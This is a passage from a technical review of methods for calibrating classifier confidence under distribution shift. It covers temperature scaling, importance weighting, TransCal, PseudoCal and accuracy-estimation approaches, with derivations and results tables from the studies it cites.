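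Poor ranking is harder to demonstrate than overconfidence. Lehmann and colleagues tested whether models could avoid errors by declining to answer when their confidence was low. Under the heaviest cloud, the models still answered nearly every time. This shows that they gave wrong answers with high confidence, but it doesn't show that the ranking was poor. A fixed confidence threshold would fail in the same way if the ranking were sound and all the confidences were too high.

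### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, established the problem on a large scale. They compared seven methods, all of which they trained and tuned without shifted data:

- the network with no correction;
- temperature scaling fitted on a source validation set;
- an ensemble of ten networks trained from different random starting points;
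- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and averages many runs;
- stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution over the network's weights;
- dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer.

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments used residual networks with 20 and 50 layers, respectively, and tested them on 16 kinds of image corruption, such as Gaussian blur, at five intensities, giving 80 shifted test sets per dataset. The MNIST experiments rotated or moved the digits. The Criteo experiments used 37 million advertising records to predict clicks, and replaced categorical features with random values at increasing rates. The metrics were accuracy, Brier score, NLL and ECE, with a ranking measure in place of accuracy for Criteo.

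This table shows how ECE varied across the shifted versions of three datasets.

| Dataset | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No correction | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| | Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| | Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | No correction | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
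| | Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| | Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Criteo | No correction | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| | Dropout | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| | Ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the ensemble, which averages several networks, at the lower quartile but a much higher one at the upper quartile. Its ECE was low under mild corruption and rose markedly as the corruption got stronger. On ImageNet, temperature scaling ranked third of six methods at the lower quartile and fourth at the median and upper quartile. It still did better than no correction at every quartile on both image datasets. Ensembles performed best on images overall.

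At all three quartiles on Criteo, temperature scaling did worse than no correction, and it ranked fifth of seven methods. As more features became random, the chance that a randomly chosen clicked advertisement scored higher than a randomly chosen unclicked one also fell, and no temperature can reverse that. Raising the temperature pushes every probability towards 50% rather than towards the base rate, which is about 25% clicks.

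On shifted MNIST data, temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than nearly every method except the uncorrected network. Ovadia and colleagues also trained a text classifier on ten newsgroup topics and gave it posts from ten others. None of the classifier's labels was correct for these posts, so they checked only whether it became less certain, and temperature scaling made little difference.

The study shows convincingly that good calibration on source data doesn't guarantee good calibration after a shift. Its exact rankings deserve less weight, because the shifts were artificial and most results came from one network design per dataset.

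Tomani and colleagues tested more network designs, four on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet, and more correction methods. All the source-fitted methods did well on unshifted images but became increasingly overconfident as the shift grew. Isotonic regression can fit the source curve much more closely than a single temperature, but it raised the average ECE for six of the seven ImageNet networks compared with no correction.

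### When source-fitted scaling still helps

In the same experiments, source-fitted temperature scaling lowered the average ECE for nine of the eleven networks. Some of the gains were large:

| Network | No correction | Source-fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.323 | 0.158 |
| MobileNetv2, CIFAR-10 | 0.159 | 0.150 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.129 | 0.043 |
| Xception, ImageNet | 0.205 | 0.068 |
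| EfficientNetB7, ImageNet | 0.092 | 0.135 |
| MobileNetv2, ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.143 |

These averages may understate the method's calibration error, because Tomani and colleagues pooled all intensities of a corruption before computing ECE. Underconfidence on mild corruptions can then cancel overconfidence on strong ones.

The example with constant margins suggests why the results differ so much. A network that is overconfident on the source gets a temperature above 1. If accuracy drops on the target, this correction is too small but goes in the right direction. With a margin of 4, it reduces the target gap from 0.23 to 0.20. If the margin is 2 and source accuracy is still 95%, the network's confidence is 0.88, so it is underconfident on the source and gets a temperature of 0.68. If accuracy then falls to 75% on the target, this temperature widens the gap from 0.13 to 0.20. A temperature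 below 1 would explain the two ImageNet networks that got worse, and the Criteo results too. The problem may be common for graph networks, which Bahi notes are often underconfident on source data.

A model that is already calibrated on the source gets a temperature close to 1, so the correction does almost nothing. This probably explains why Lehmann and colleagues, who fitted temperatures on 400 labelled images per dataset, found that scaling could not counteract the damage from shift. On two of their datasets, average ECE was about 0.02 on clean images. Under heavy cloud, it reached 0.44 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.25 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

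The fitted temperature is therefore a rough guide, available before any shifted data, to whether the correction will help. If it is well above 1, the correction will probably help on a harder target, though not enough. If it is below 1, leaving the model uncorrected may be safer. This assumes that accuracy will fall more than confidence, which is not guaranteed for any particular target. Pampari and Ermon adapted an MNIST digit classifier to postal digits, on which it was 70% accurate, and it was still clearly miscalibrated after scaling with a temperature fitted on MNIST. On natural shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues found that plain temperature scaling on single models did worse than a version that also used unrelated texture photographs.

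A few target labels can help more than many source labels. In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, a source-fitted correction did harm in 34% of transfers between tasks, compared with 9% for a temperature fitted on 16 labelled target examples. The comparison is imperfect because the source-fitted method was Platt scaling, which fits an offset as well as a scale, and it had only 24 source examples.

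## Reweighting source examples to match the target inputs

A change in the mix of inputs can break calibration even when the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. Importance weighting is an attempt to undo that change. One gives more weight to the source examples that are more common in the target, then fits the temperature, or another correction, on the weighted examples. The argument for it has three premises:

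1. The probability of each label given the input is the same in source and target.
2. Every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source.
3. One can estimate the weights accurately from finite samples.

The first two make the weighted source loss equal to the target loss, and the third makes the equality useful.

### Deriving the identity

Let ℓ(x, y) be the loss on one example, such as its NLL at a given temperature. Its average over the target is

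E_q[ℓ(X, Y)] = Σₓ q(x) Σ_y q(y | x) ℓ(x, y).

The first premise lets us replace q(y | x) with p(y | x). The second lets us multiply and divide by p(x) without dividing by zero:

E_q[ℓ(X, Y)] = Σₓ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · Σ_y p(y | x) ℓ(x, y) = E_p[w(X) ℓ(X, Y)].

The importance weight w(x) = q(x) / p(x) depends only on the inputs, and the labels on the right-hand side all come from the source. With unlimited data, the temperature that minimizes the weighted source loss is therefore the oracle temperature.

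In the earlier example of clear and foggy images, fog affects half of the target. If it affects only 10% of the source, an unweighted fit gives a temperature of 1.46. The correct weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for clear images and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for foggy ones, and the weighted fit gives 1.98, the oracle value. Weighting can't improve on that value, so it doesn't remove the error that any single temperature leaves on these images.

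### Turning a discriminator into weights

Estimating the density of photographs is very hard, but only the ratio of the two densities matters. Pampari and Ermon and Park and colleagues both get it from a discriminator, a second classifier that they train to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two sets are the same size, the true probability that an input x came from the source is

g(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)) = 1 / (1 + w(x)),

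and rearranging gives

w(x) = (1 − g(x)) / g(x).

If the source and target sets differ in size, one also multiplies each weight by the number of source inputs and divides it by the number of target inputs. Training the discriminator requires no class labels, because it only predicts which set an input came from, which is already known. For the same reason, one can check the discriminator's calibration on held-out data, which is impossible for the main classifier on the target without class labels.

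The weight is very sensitive to the discriminator's output g when g is small. Reducing g from 0.52 to 0.51 raises the weight from 0.92 to 0.96, but reducing it from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the weight from 49 to 99. As a result, the source examples that matter most, those that look like target inputs, have the least reliable weights.

### How much data the weights leave

Even perfect weights have a cost, because most of the data may end up contributing almost nothing. The effective sample size measures this:

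n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

It is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average.

| Weights on 1,000 source examples | Calculation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 1,000² / 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 on one half and 1.8 on the other | 1,000² / (500 × 0.04 + 500 × 3.24) | about 610 |
| Ten examples share 90% of the weight | 1 / (10 × 0.09² + 990 × 0.0001²) | about 12 |

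The weights in the middle row come from the earlier example of two patient groups, where they turn the source rate of 0.80 into the correct target rate of 0.72. In the last row, the fitted temperature depends mainly on how many of ten examples the model happens to get wrong.

Pampari and Ermon use a bound from importance weighting theory that connects this loss to the distance between source and target. In the bound's simplest form, for losses between 0 and 1, the variance of a single weighted loss is at most E_p[w(X)²] minus the square of the average target loss. In large samples n_eff is close to n / E_p[w(X)²], so as the distributions move apart, the variance bound rises and n_eff falls.

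The effective sample size can be high even when the source does not cover the whole target. Suppose half the target looks exactly like the source and the other half is a kind of image that the source never contains. Every source example then has a weight of 0.5. Because the weights are equal, n_eff is the full 1,000, even though the source covers only half the target. The average weight would show this gap, because the true weights average to the share of the target that the source covers. Normalizing the weights, as Pampari and Ermon do, removes this information.

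### Known weights work, estimated weights often don't

Pampari and Ermon feed the discriminator features from a late layer of a trained classifier instead of raw images, since the source and target domains usually overlap more in those features. They turn the discriminator's outputs into weights and fit the calibration correction on held-out source examples by minimizing the weighted negative log-likelihood.

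They first removed the estimation problem altogether. From CIFAR-10 they took pairs of classes and mixed them in different ratios for source and target, which fixes the true weights. (This is also a label shift, so one could find the same weights from the class proportions alone.) These are the ECEs for temperature scaling:

| Class ratio in source and target | No correction | Unweighted | Weighted | Oracle |
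|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:4 and 4:1 | 0.134 | 0.124 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| 2:5 and 3:4 | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 5:1 and 1:3 | 0.142 | 0.144 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| 2:3 and 5:1 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

With the true weights, correcting calibration with source labels worked almost as well as using target labels. When Pampari and Ermon added noise to the weights, the advantage of the weighted correction shrank, and with enough noise it did worse than no correction. It could also do worse than the unweighted correction when there were very few calibration examples.

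They then estimated the weights on Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Their classifiers had already gone through domain adaptation, which trains a network on labelled source and unlabelled target inputs together. Averaging their ECEs over all 12 pairs of styles gives a mixed picture:

| Correction | Unweighted | Estimated weights | Fitted with target labels |
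|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.036 |
| Platt scaling | 0.134 | 0.088 | 0.063 |

With no correction, the average is 0.103. Weighting improved temperature scaling on six pairs and made it worse on the other six. It improved Platt scaling, here a logistic regression on the classifier's outputs for all classes, on 11 pairs and tied on one. Platt scaling fits many more parameters to the source, which may be why it had more source-specific error for the weights to remove.

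Weighting had mixed results on Office-31, a set of pictures of 31 kinds of office object. It cut the ECE of temperature scaling from 0.136 to 0.039 when the shift was from webcam pictures to Amazon product pictures, but raised it from 0.045 to 0.081 in the opposite direction. Pampari and Ermon suspect that the discriminator overfitted because the Amazon set is much larger than the webcam set.

### What errors in the weights can cost

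Park and colleagues worked out how far estimation errors can spoil the result. Write B for the Brier score of a single example and ŵ for the estimated weight. Then

E_q[B] = E_p[ŵB] + E_p[(w − ŵ)B].

One can compute the first term. The second is the damage from wrong weights, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size is at most

√(E_p[B²] · E_p[(w − ŵ)²]).

Now assume that no weight exceeds some number U, so that g is never below 1/(1 + U), and hold the estimate ĝ to the same limit. Since w − ŵ = (ĝ − g) / (gĝ),

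E_p[(w − ŵ)²] ≤ (1 + U)⁴ · E_p[(ĝ − g)²].

The fourth power makes this guarantee weak. If weights can reach 9, a typical error of just 0.01 in the discriminator's probabilities is compatible with a typical error of 1 in the weights, which is as large as the average weight. (Their published proof also assumes that B never exceeds 1, when it can reach 2, but correcting this changes only a constant.)

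Their algorithm follows from the bound. It first calibrates a discriminator by temperature scaling, then fits the main temperature by minimizing a weighted Brier score. The target Brier score is never lower than the target calibration error, so a small score guarantees a small error. Based on the bound, they use ŵ + ½ as the weight, which keeps every source example in the fit and the fit a little closer to the source.

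The second premise often fails for images, so they add a learned feature map. They train it so that a discriminator can't tell source features from target features while a classifier can still predict the source labels. They then freeze the map and train a new discriminator on its output. The digit sets in their tests are MNIST, the postal digits of USPS and the house numbers of SVHN, and the last row uses Office-31. The numbers are average target ECEs over ten runs, in percent:

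| Source and target | No correction | Source-fitted temperature | Weights only | Weights and learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST to USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| DSLR camera to Amazon | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

Weights alone worked very well on the first pair but did worse than plain temperature scaling on two others. From MNIST to SVHN, the ECE also varied between runs that differed only in the algorithm's random choices, with a standard deviation of 9 points for weights alone and 5.6 for the full method. On this pair, nearly all the weights were close to zero, so the result depended on a few examples whose weights changed from run to run.

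The last row shows a different kind of failure. Accuracy on the Amazon pictures was about 30%, so an ECE of 66% means average confidence was around 96%. The camera set has only 74 calibration examples. If the classifier gets nearly all of them right, the fitted temperature will be very low, and reweighting can't fix this because there are too few errors to give more weight to. The learned features gave an ECE of 21.4% without any weights, so they account for almost all the improvement on this pair.

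### Equal features need not mean equal labels

Learned features help with the second premise but can violate the first. Let φ(x) be the features of input x. If the weights depend only on φ(x), the derivation requires p(y | φ(x)) = q(y | φ(x)), which does not follow from p(y | x) = q(y | x). Inputs that share features can have different true probabilities, just like inputs that share a score, so a change in their mix can change their average probability. In the example of the two patient groups, a feature map that merges the groups makes every weight 1, so the weighted rate stays at 0.80 while the true rate falls to 0.72.

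Training the features to match can do more harm than merging groups. Suppose the source contains photographs and the target contains sketches, each half cats and half dogs. A feature map could place the cat sketches exactly where the dog photographs are, and the dog sketches where the cat photographs are. The two feature distributions would match perfectly, all the weights would be 1, and the effective sample size would be the full sample, so none of the usual diagnostics would show a problem. But a classifier with 95% accuracy and 95% confidence on photographs would have 5% accuracy on sketches, still with 95% confidence.

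Choosing the features therefore involves a trade-off. If the features keep every detail, photographs are easy to tell from sketches, and the weights become extreme or meaningless. Discarding the differences between them gives moderate weights but may remove information needed to predict the label, and without target labels nobody can tell which differences are safe to discard.

### TransCal and its tests

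*Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) introduces TransCal, a method developed to make the weights more stable. Like the earlier methods, it uses a discriminator on the network's features and produces a single temperature. It differs in what it minimizes, how it treats large weights and how it reduces noise.

TransCal minimizes a weighted ECE because the NLL and the Brier score also reflect things other than calibration. The importance-weighting identity does not strictly cover ECE, because it applies to averages of per-example losses, whereas ECE uses the absolute gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin. Estimating the target ECE properly requires weighting each bin's accuracy, confidence and size.

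To control large weights, it replaces ŵ with ŵ^λ, where λ lies between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 makes all weights equal, and λ = 1 leaves them unchanged. If the weights are accurate, using an intermediate λ is equivalent to calibrating for a distribution proportional to p(x)^(1−λ) q(x)^λ, which lies between the source and the target. For weights of 0.2 and 1.8 on equal halves, λ = 0.5 raises the effective sample size from 610 to 800. This makes the estimate more precise but biases it towards the source, moving the estimated rate in the two-group example from the correct 0.72 to 0.75.

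TransCal picks λ and the temperature together by minimizing the estimated error. The user doesn't have to tune λ, but this is a questionable way to choose it. The estimate can be low because the model is well calibrated or because the weights are wrong, and the search can't distinguish the two.

The remaining noise is the job of control variates. If t is a quantity with known mean τ, one can replace an estimate u with

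u + a(t − τ), where a = −Cov(u, t) / Var(t).

This keeps the mean of u and lowers its variance. TransCal does it twice. The first time, t is the weight, whose mean should be 1, and this corrects for samples that happen to contain too many high-weight examples. The second time, t indicates whether the prediction is right, and its mean should equal the model's confidence. Both means are only approximate, because flattened weights average less than 1 (0.89 in the example above) and accuracy equals confidence only if the model is already calibrated on the source.

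On nine Office-Home pairs, the average ECE was 26.8% with no correction, 16.8% with a source-fitted temperature, 19.8% with Park and colleagues' method, 13.5% with TransCal and 6.2% with the oracle temperature. TransCal's average rose to 14.5% without the flattening and to 18.6% without the control variates. On Amazon reviews of four kinds of product, the average ECE was 9.2% with a source-fitted temperature and 5.9% with TransCal.

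Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), who developed a rival method, got very different results when they retested both weighting methods on some of the same datasets in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*. This table compares the ECEs in percent. In VisDA, the source images are computer-generated and the target images are real photographs. Both groups used the same adaptation method for it.

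| Method | Sketches, Wang and colleagues | Sketches, Salvador and colleagues | VisDA, Wang and colleagues | VisDA, Salvador and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 19.7 | 22.3 | 30.5 | 23.3 |
| Source-fitted temperature | 14.7 | 16.1 | 29.1 | 24.6 |
| Park and colleagues | 14.2 | 38.8 | 30.4 | 24.2 |
| TransCal | 8.1 | 52.2 | 16.1 | 25.9 |

The choice of network probably explains the results on sketches. Wang and colleagues used a network adapted to the target, while Salvador and colleagues used an ordinary ImageNet network, whose features probably separate photographs from sketches almost perfectly. Salvador and colleagues attribute the poor results in such cases to bad weight estimates. That does not explain their results on VisDA, where they tried six adaptation methods and TransCal did worse than no correction with every one. Part of the reason may be that they measured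 calibration on target images that the network had not seen during adaptation.

Weighting did well in the retest on Office-Home, where TransCal had the lowest average ECE of all six methods, at 11.3% compared with 13.9% for a source-fitted temperature. On ImageNet-V2, a new collection of photographs made to resemble ImageNet, TransCal never beat a source-fitted temperature, and on one version its ECE was 12.3% compared with 4.8% for the source-fitted temperature. Weighting seems to help in some cases of moderate shift after adaptation, but nothing in the unlabelled data reliably identifies those cases in advance.

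### Lowering confidence where the source is thin

In *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) use the density ratio to change the predictions themselves. They set up a game in which one player chooses the predicted probabilities f to minimize the expected log loss on the target. An adversary chooses the labels' probabilities to maximize that loss, but must match certain averages of the features in the labelled source data.

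The solution of the game is the least certain prediction that still fits the source, so one maximizes the entropy of f over target inputs subject to the source averages. If θ_y holds the multipliers for class y, setting the derivative at input x to zero gives

−q(x)(log f_y(x) + 1) + p(x) θ_y · φ(x) + constant = 0,

where the constant is the same for every class. Hence

f_y(x) ∝ exp( [p(x) / q(x)] · θ_y · φ(x) ).

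This is a softmax with its logits divided by w(x), so each input has its own temperature. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.84 when the input is equally common in both domains, and 0.48 when it is four times as common in the target as in the source. An input that never occurs in the source gets equal probabilities for all classes, a cautious prediction for a case that importance weighting cannot handle.

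Giving every class equal probability on an unfamiliar input is cautious, but it is calibrated only if the label really is unpredictable, and a classifier may do quite well on such inputs. Wang and colleagues report that their method's predictions tend to be underconfident, though better calibrated than those of an ordinary network or temperature scaling on Office-31, Office-Home and VisDA.

They also train the discriminator jointly with the classifier, so the estimated ratios adjust to improve classification. They warn against treating these ratios, which stay between about 0.1 and 10, as true density ratios, and concede that the covariate shift assumption may not hold at the start of training. The theory therefore motivates the form of the prediction but does not guarantee its calibration.

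Their most striking results are on ImageNet-V2, which they divided into five groups by how often human annotators had agreed that an image showed its class. In the group with the least agreement, ECE was 0.269 for the ordinary network, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.013 for the robust method. The robust method's ECE in the other four groups was between 0.001 and 0.004. Values that low call for caution because the whole set has only 10,000 images, and chance alone would usually give even a perfectly calibrated classifier a higher ECE in groups that small.

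### Replacing the density ratio

Later methods try to avoid estimating w(x). Salvador and colleagues use only the model's outputs. They pixelate labelled source images at five strengths, fit a temperature for the clean set and for each pixelated set, and use the temperature from the set whose average confidence is closest to the target's. This gave an ECE of 10.7% on the sketches, compared with 16.1% for the ordinary source-fitted temperature, and 100 target images were enough to choose the set. The method assumes that a pixelated set and a target set with the same average confidence also have the same accuracy. On Office-Home, its average ECE was 14.3%, slightly higher than with no correction.

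Dong and colleagues object that weights become unstable when the density ratio is large or unbounded. They instead propose a training loss that compares the average of ηₖ, the true probability of each class, between source and target inputs in the same confidence bin. A second output layer of the network estimates ηₖ. The loss weights each bin by its share of target inputs, so a few source inputs still have a large influence when they share a bin with many target inputs, much as they would under importance weighting. Dong and colleagues' 2026 digit benchmark includes TransCal and the distributionally robust method as baselines.

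This loss still relies on the first premise and on a different form of the second. The extra layer learns ηₖ from source labels and uses the same features as the classifier. On inputs unlike anything in the source, its estimates can be wrong in the same way as the classifier's probabilities, so the two averages can agree even when the confidence is wrong.

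## Calibrating from the model's own predictions on target data

Importance weighting fits a correction on source examples and uses the target inputs only to decide how much each example counts. A more direct approach is to run the model on the target inputs and fit the temperature there. We can compute the model's confidence on those inputs exactly, but we need labels to measure its accuracy. The obvious substitute is pseudo-labels, which treat the model's own predictions as true.

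### Why pseudo-labels alone fail

If we label every target input with the model's predicted class and fit a temperature in the usual way, the model's accuracy appears to be 100%. The NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero, so every prediction ends up with a confidence near 1. The calibration error then equals the true error rate.

Using the model's full probability vector as a soft label avoids this collapse but leaves the model unchanged. If f is the current output and f_T the output after temperature scaling, the cross-entropy −Σₖ fₖ log f_T,ₖ is smallest when f_T = f, which means T = 1. Like the certainty that hard pseudo-labels produce, this result doesn't depend on how often the model is right.

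Hu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-Calibration*, tried hard pseudo-labels on networks that had already gone through domain adaptation. All the numbers are percentages:

| Source and target | Error rate | ECE, no correction | ECE, pseudo-labels | ECE, oracle temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSLR camera to Amazon pictures | 32.5 | 16.4 | 32.5 | 2.3 |
| Clip art to product pictures | 26.3 | 22.1 | 26.3 | 3.1 |
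| Photographs to clip art | 47.0 | 9.8 | 47.0 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet to sketches | 65.7 | 34.7 | 65.7 | 4.4 |

With pseudo-labels, the ECE equals the error rate in every row, as expected from the argument. Keeping only the most confident pseudo-labels barely helped, giving an ECE of 31.7% in the first row.

A useful method therefore needs some information about the errors from a source other than the predictions. Without target labels, that source has to be an assumption.

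### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation has the same circularity. It updates some of the network's weights on unlabelled target inputs after deployment, often by reducing the entropy of the predictions, H = −Σₖ fₖ log fₖ. This entropy is the expected NLL if the labels came from the model's own probabilities. It is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has probability 1. Reducing it tends to move class boundaries away from regions with many inputs, which can improve accuracy.

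The effect on confidence is easy to derive for two classes. Let m > 0 be the margin and p = σ(m) the confidence. Since dH/dp = log((1 − p)/p) = −m and dp/dm = p(1 − p),

dH/dm = −m p(1 − p).

The derivative of the entropy with respect to the margin is negative for every positive margin, so reducing the entropy increases the margin whether the prediction is right or wrong. The effect is strongest at a confidence of about 0.82, where even a calibrated model is wrong 18% of the time. The model stays calibrated only if its accuracy rises as fast as its confidence. If entropy minimization continues, confidence approaches 1 and the calibration error approaches the error rate.

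Methods that adapt a network before deployment show this pattern. Hu and colleagues adapted a network from art to clip art by self-training, which trains the network on its own target predictions. Between the 10th and the 1,000th training step, accuracy rose from 11% to 49%, but ECE also rose, from 7.7% to 22.3%. In *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, Penso and Goldberger (2024) tested DANN, a method that makes source and target features hard to tell apart. They also tested a variant, DANN+E, which gives more weight to inputs with low-entropy predictions. The variant had a higher calibration error on all nine Office-Home pairs, averaging 30.0% against 24.0% for DANN. An oracle temperature reduced the variant's error to 2.8%, so most of the error was overconfidence that a single temperature could have corrected. Neither experiment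 updates a network continually on incoming data, so they support the mechanism but don't show how large the effect is in deployment.

### Using known class proportions

Mozafari and colleagues avoid the collapse by letting each target input count towards several classes. An input has a weight of 1 for its predicted class. For any other class k, its weight is the odds q(k | x) / (1 − q(k | x)), so an input with a 20% chance of belonging to class k adds a quarter of an example to that class.

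These odds depend on the true probabilities, which are unknown, so the method needs two assumptions. The first is that the model's logits are all too large or too small by the same factor w, but otherwise correct. The second is that the target has the same class proportions as the source, so they are known. The method sets w to bring the weights for each class as close as possible to its known proportion, then finds the temperature that minimizes the weighted NLL. With two classes, the second step always returns T = w, so the temperature depends entirely on how w was matched to the class proportions.

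Class proportions are weak evidence of how many errors a model makes. If a model mistakes as many cats for dogs as dogs for cats, the predicted proportions are correct whether 5% or 25% of the predictions are wrong. In the earlier example where the margins stay at 4 while accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, this method would give the same temperature at both accuracies.

When source and target had the same distribution, the method lowered the NLL for all 12 combinations of network and dataset, though never by as much as labelled temperature scaling. For one CIFAR-10 network, the NLL fell from 0.313 to 0.234, compared with 0.207 when labels were available. For another, it fell only from 0.290 to 0.285, compared with 0.222 with labels. On rotated, moved and noisy images, the method had a better Brier score than a source-fitted temperature and came close to the oracle temperature. These changes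 to the images don't alter the class proportions, so the second assumption was true by design.

### Mixing target inputs

Hu and colleagues create the missing errors by making the inputs harder. Their method, PseudoCal, has four steps:

1. Pick two target images, x₁ and x₂, with different predicted classes.
2. Blend their pixels to make 0.65x₁ + 0.35x₂, and label the blend with the predicted class of x₁.
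3. Run the unchanged network on the blend. The prediction counts as correct if it matches the label and as an error if it does not.
4. Repeat this for many pairs and fit a temperature on the blends in the usual way.

The fitted temperature depends on the balance between correct and wrong predictions, so any labelled set with the same balance at similar confidences should give nearly the same temperature. PseudoCal relies on the cluster assumption that inputs far from the boundary between classes are usually classified correctly and most errors occur near it. If blending an input with an image from another class doesn't change the prediction, the input was probably far from the boundary, so the original prediction was probably right.

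Suppose the inputs lie on a line with the boundary at 0, and x₂ = −1. An input x₁ > 0 changes class when 0.65x₁ − 0.35 < 0, or x₁ < 0.54. The method therefore uses the share of inputs near the boundary to estimate the error rate, and the mixing ratio sets the cut-off for "near". A ratio of 0.8 would lower the cut-off to 0.25, and a ratio of 0.51 would raise it to 0.96. The best ratio depends on the true error rate, which is unknown. Hu and colleagues used 0.65 throughout and found that values from 0.6 to 0.8 worked best in a test with two adaptation methods.

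This single setting worked well on four benchmarks. DomainNet is a large set of photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. Each number is an average ECE in percent over six adaptation methods:

| Benchmark | No correction | Source-fitted temperature | TransCal | PseudoCal | Oracle temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 17.1 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Office-31 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
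| VisDA | 16.2 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| DomainNet | 12.6 | 9.2 | 17.7 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

Blending images with the same predicted class was much worse. On the DSLR-to-Amazon pair, it gave an ECE of 19.3%, compared with 4.4% for the full method and 16.4% for no correction. Such blends rarely cross a decision boundary, so they produce too few errors.

The cluster assumption requires a network that has already learned something about the target. Hu and colleagues tested two adapted networks on sketches of ImageNet classes. For the one with 34% accuracy, PseudoCal cut the ECE from 34.7% to 8.4%. For the one with 22% accuracy, it cut the ECE only from 58.9% to 47.8%, although an oracle temperature gave 5.9%. They say the method still works at about 30% accuracy, which fairly describes the first network but not the second.

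PseudoCal can also make calibration much worse. After one training step in the run from art to clip art, the network was 2% accurate, and PseudoCal raised the ECE from 21.5% to 73.9%. Average confidence must then have been around 75%, which suggests that most predictions stayed the same when images were blended, even though nearly all were wrong. Hu and colleagues place the risk of such failures below about 15% accuracy, but a user without target labels can't tell directly whether a network is that inaccurate. The method also sometimes makes a well-calibrated model slightly worse, as with one network adapted to the DSLR pictures, where ECE rose from 4.6% to 6.6%.

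### Matching an estimated accuracy

Penso and Goldberger estimate the accuracy in each bin and choose the temperature that brings confidence closest to those estimates. They don't label individual inputs, because calculating ECE requires only the accuracy in each bin.

The method first estimates the overall target accuracy. It makes 50 altered copies of the labelled source image set by cropping, flipping, blurring and so on, and measures the network's accuracy on each copy. It also measures how far each copy is from the original set, using a distance based on means and variances. It then fits a straight line to these 50 points to predict accuracy from distance, and uses the target set's distance from the original set to estimate the target accuracy.

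Next, they sort the source predictions by confidence into equal-sized bins and do the same for the target predictions. If A_source,ₘ is the source accuracy in bin m, the estimated target accuracy in that bin is

Ã_target,ₘ = A_source,ₘ · (Ã_target / A_source),

where A_source and Ã_target are the overall source accuracy and the estimated overall target accuracy. They then search for the temperature that minimizes the average gap between these values and the mean confidence in each target bin.

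This relies on two assumptions. The first is that the overall accuracy estimate is right. If the estimate is 10 points too high, matching average confidence to it leaves a calibration error of at least 10 points. Garg and colleagues' threshold method can supply the estimate instead, but it uses only the distribution of confidence. If that distribution stays the same while accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, the method still estimates 95%.

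The second assumption is that accuracy falls by the same ratio in every bin. Suppose the source accuracy is 100% in the top half of predictions and 80% in the bottom half. If overall accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the formula gives 80% and 64%. But if the top half is still always right, the bottom half must be 44% accurate. The estimate of overall accuracy is still correct, but a temperature that reproduces the formula's values makes confidence 20 points too low in the top half and 20 points too high in the bottom half.

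Penso and Goldberger also ran the method with the true overall accuracy, which helps to separate the two sources of error. These are average calibration errors in percent on nine Office-Home pairs, computed with equal-sized bins. CDAN+E is another adaptation method that uses entropy weights.

| Adaptation method | No correction | Source-fitted temperature | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy | Oracle temperature |
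|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAN+E | 31.3 | 16.7 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| DANN+E | 30.0 | 15.4 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| DANN | 24.0 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

For DANN, errors in the accuracy estimates add almost 5 points. Most of the remaining 3 points probably come from the assumption about the bins. TransCal averaged between 22% and 30% in the same tests.

The averages don't show that the method did worse than no correction in one case. When the shift was from product pictures to ordinary photographs, it gave the DANN network a calibration error of 18.6%, compared with 15.9% for no correction and 10.9% for a source-fitted temperature. Even with the true accuracy, the method's error was 12.6%, while the oracle temperature achieved 1.2%. The assumption that accuracy falls by the same ratio in every bin must have been badly wrong for this shift.

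### Learning to predict errors from source labels

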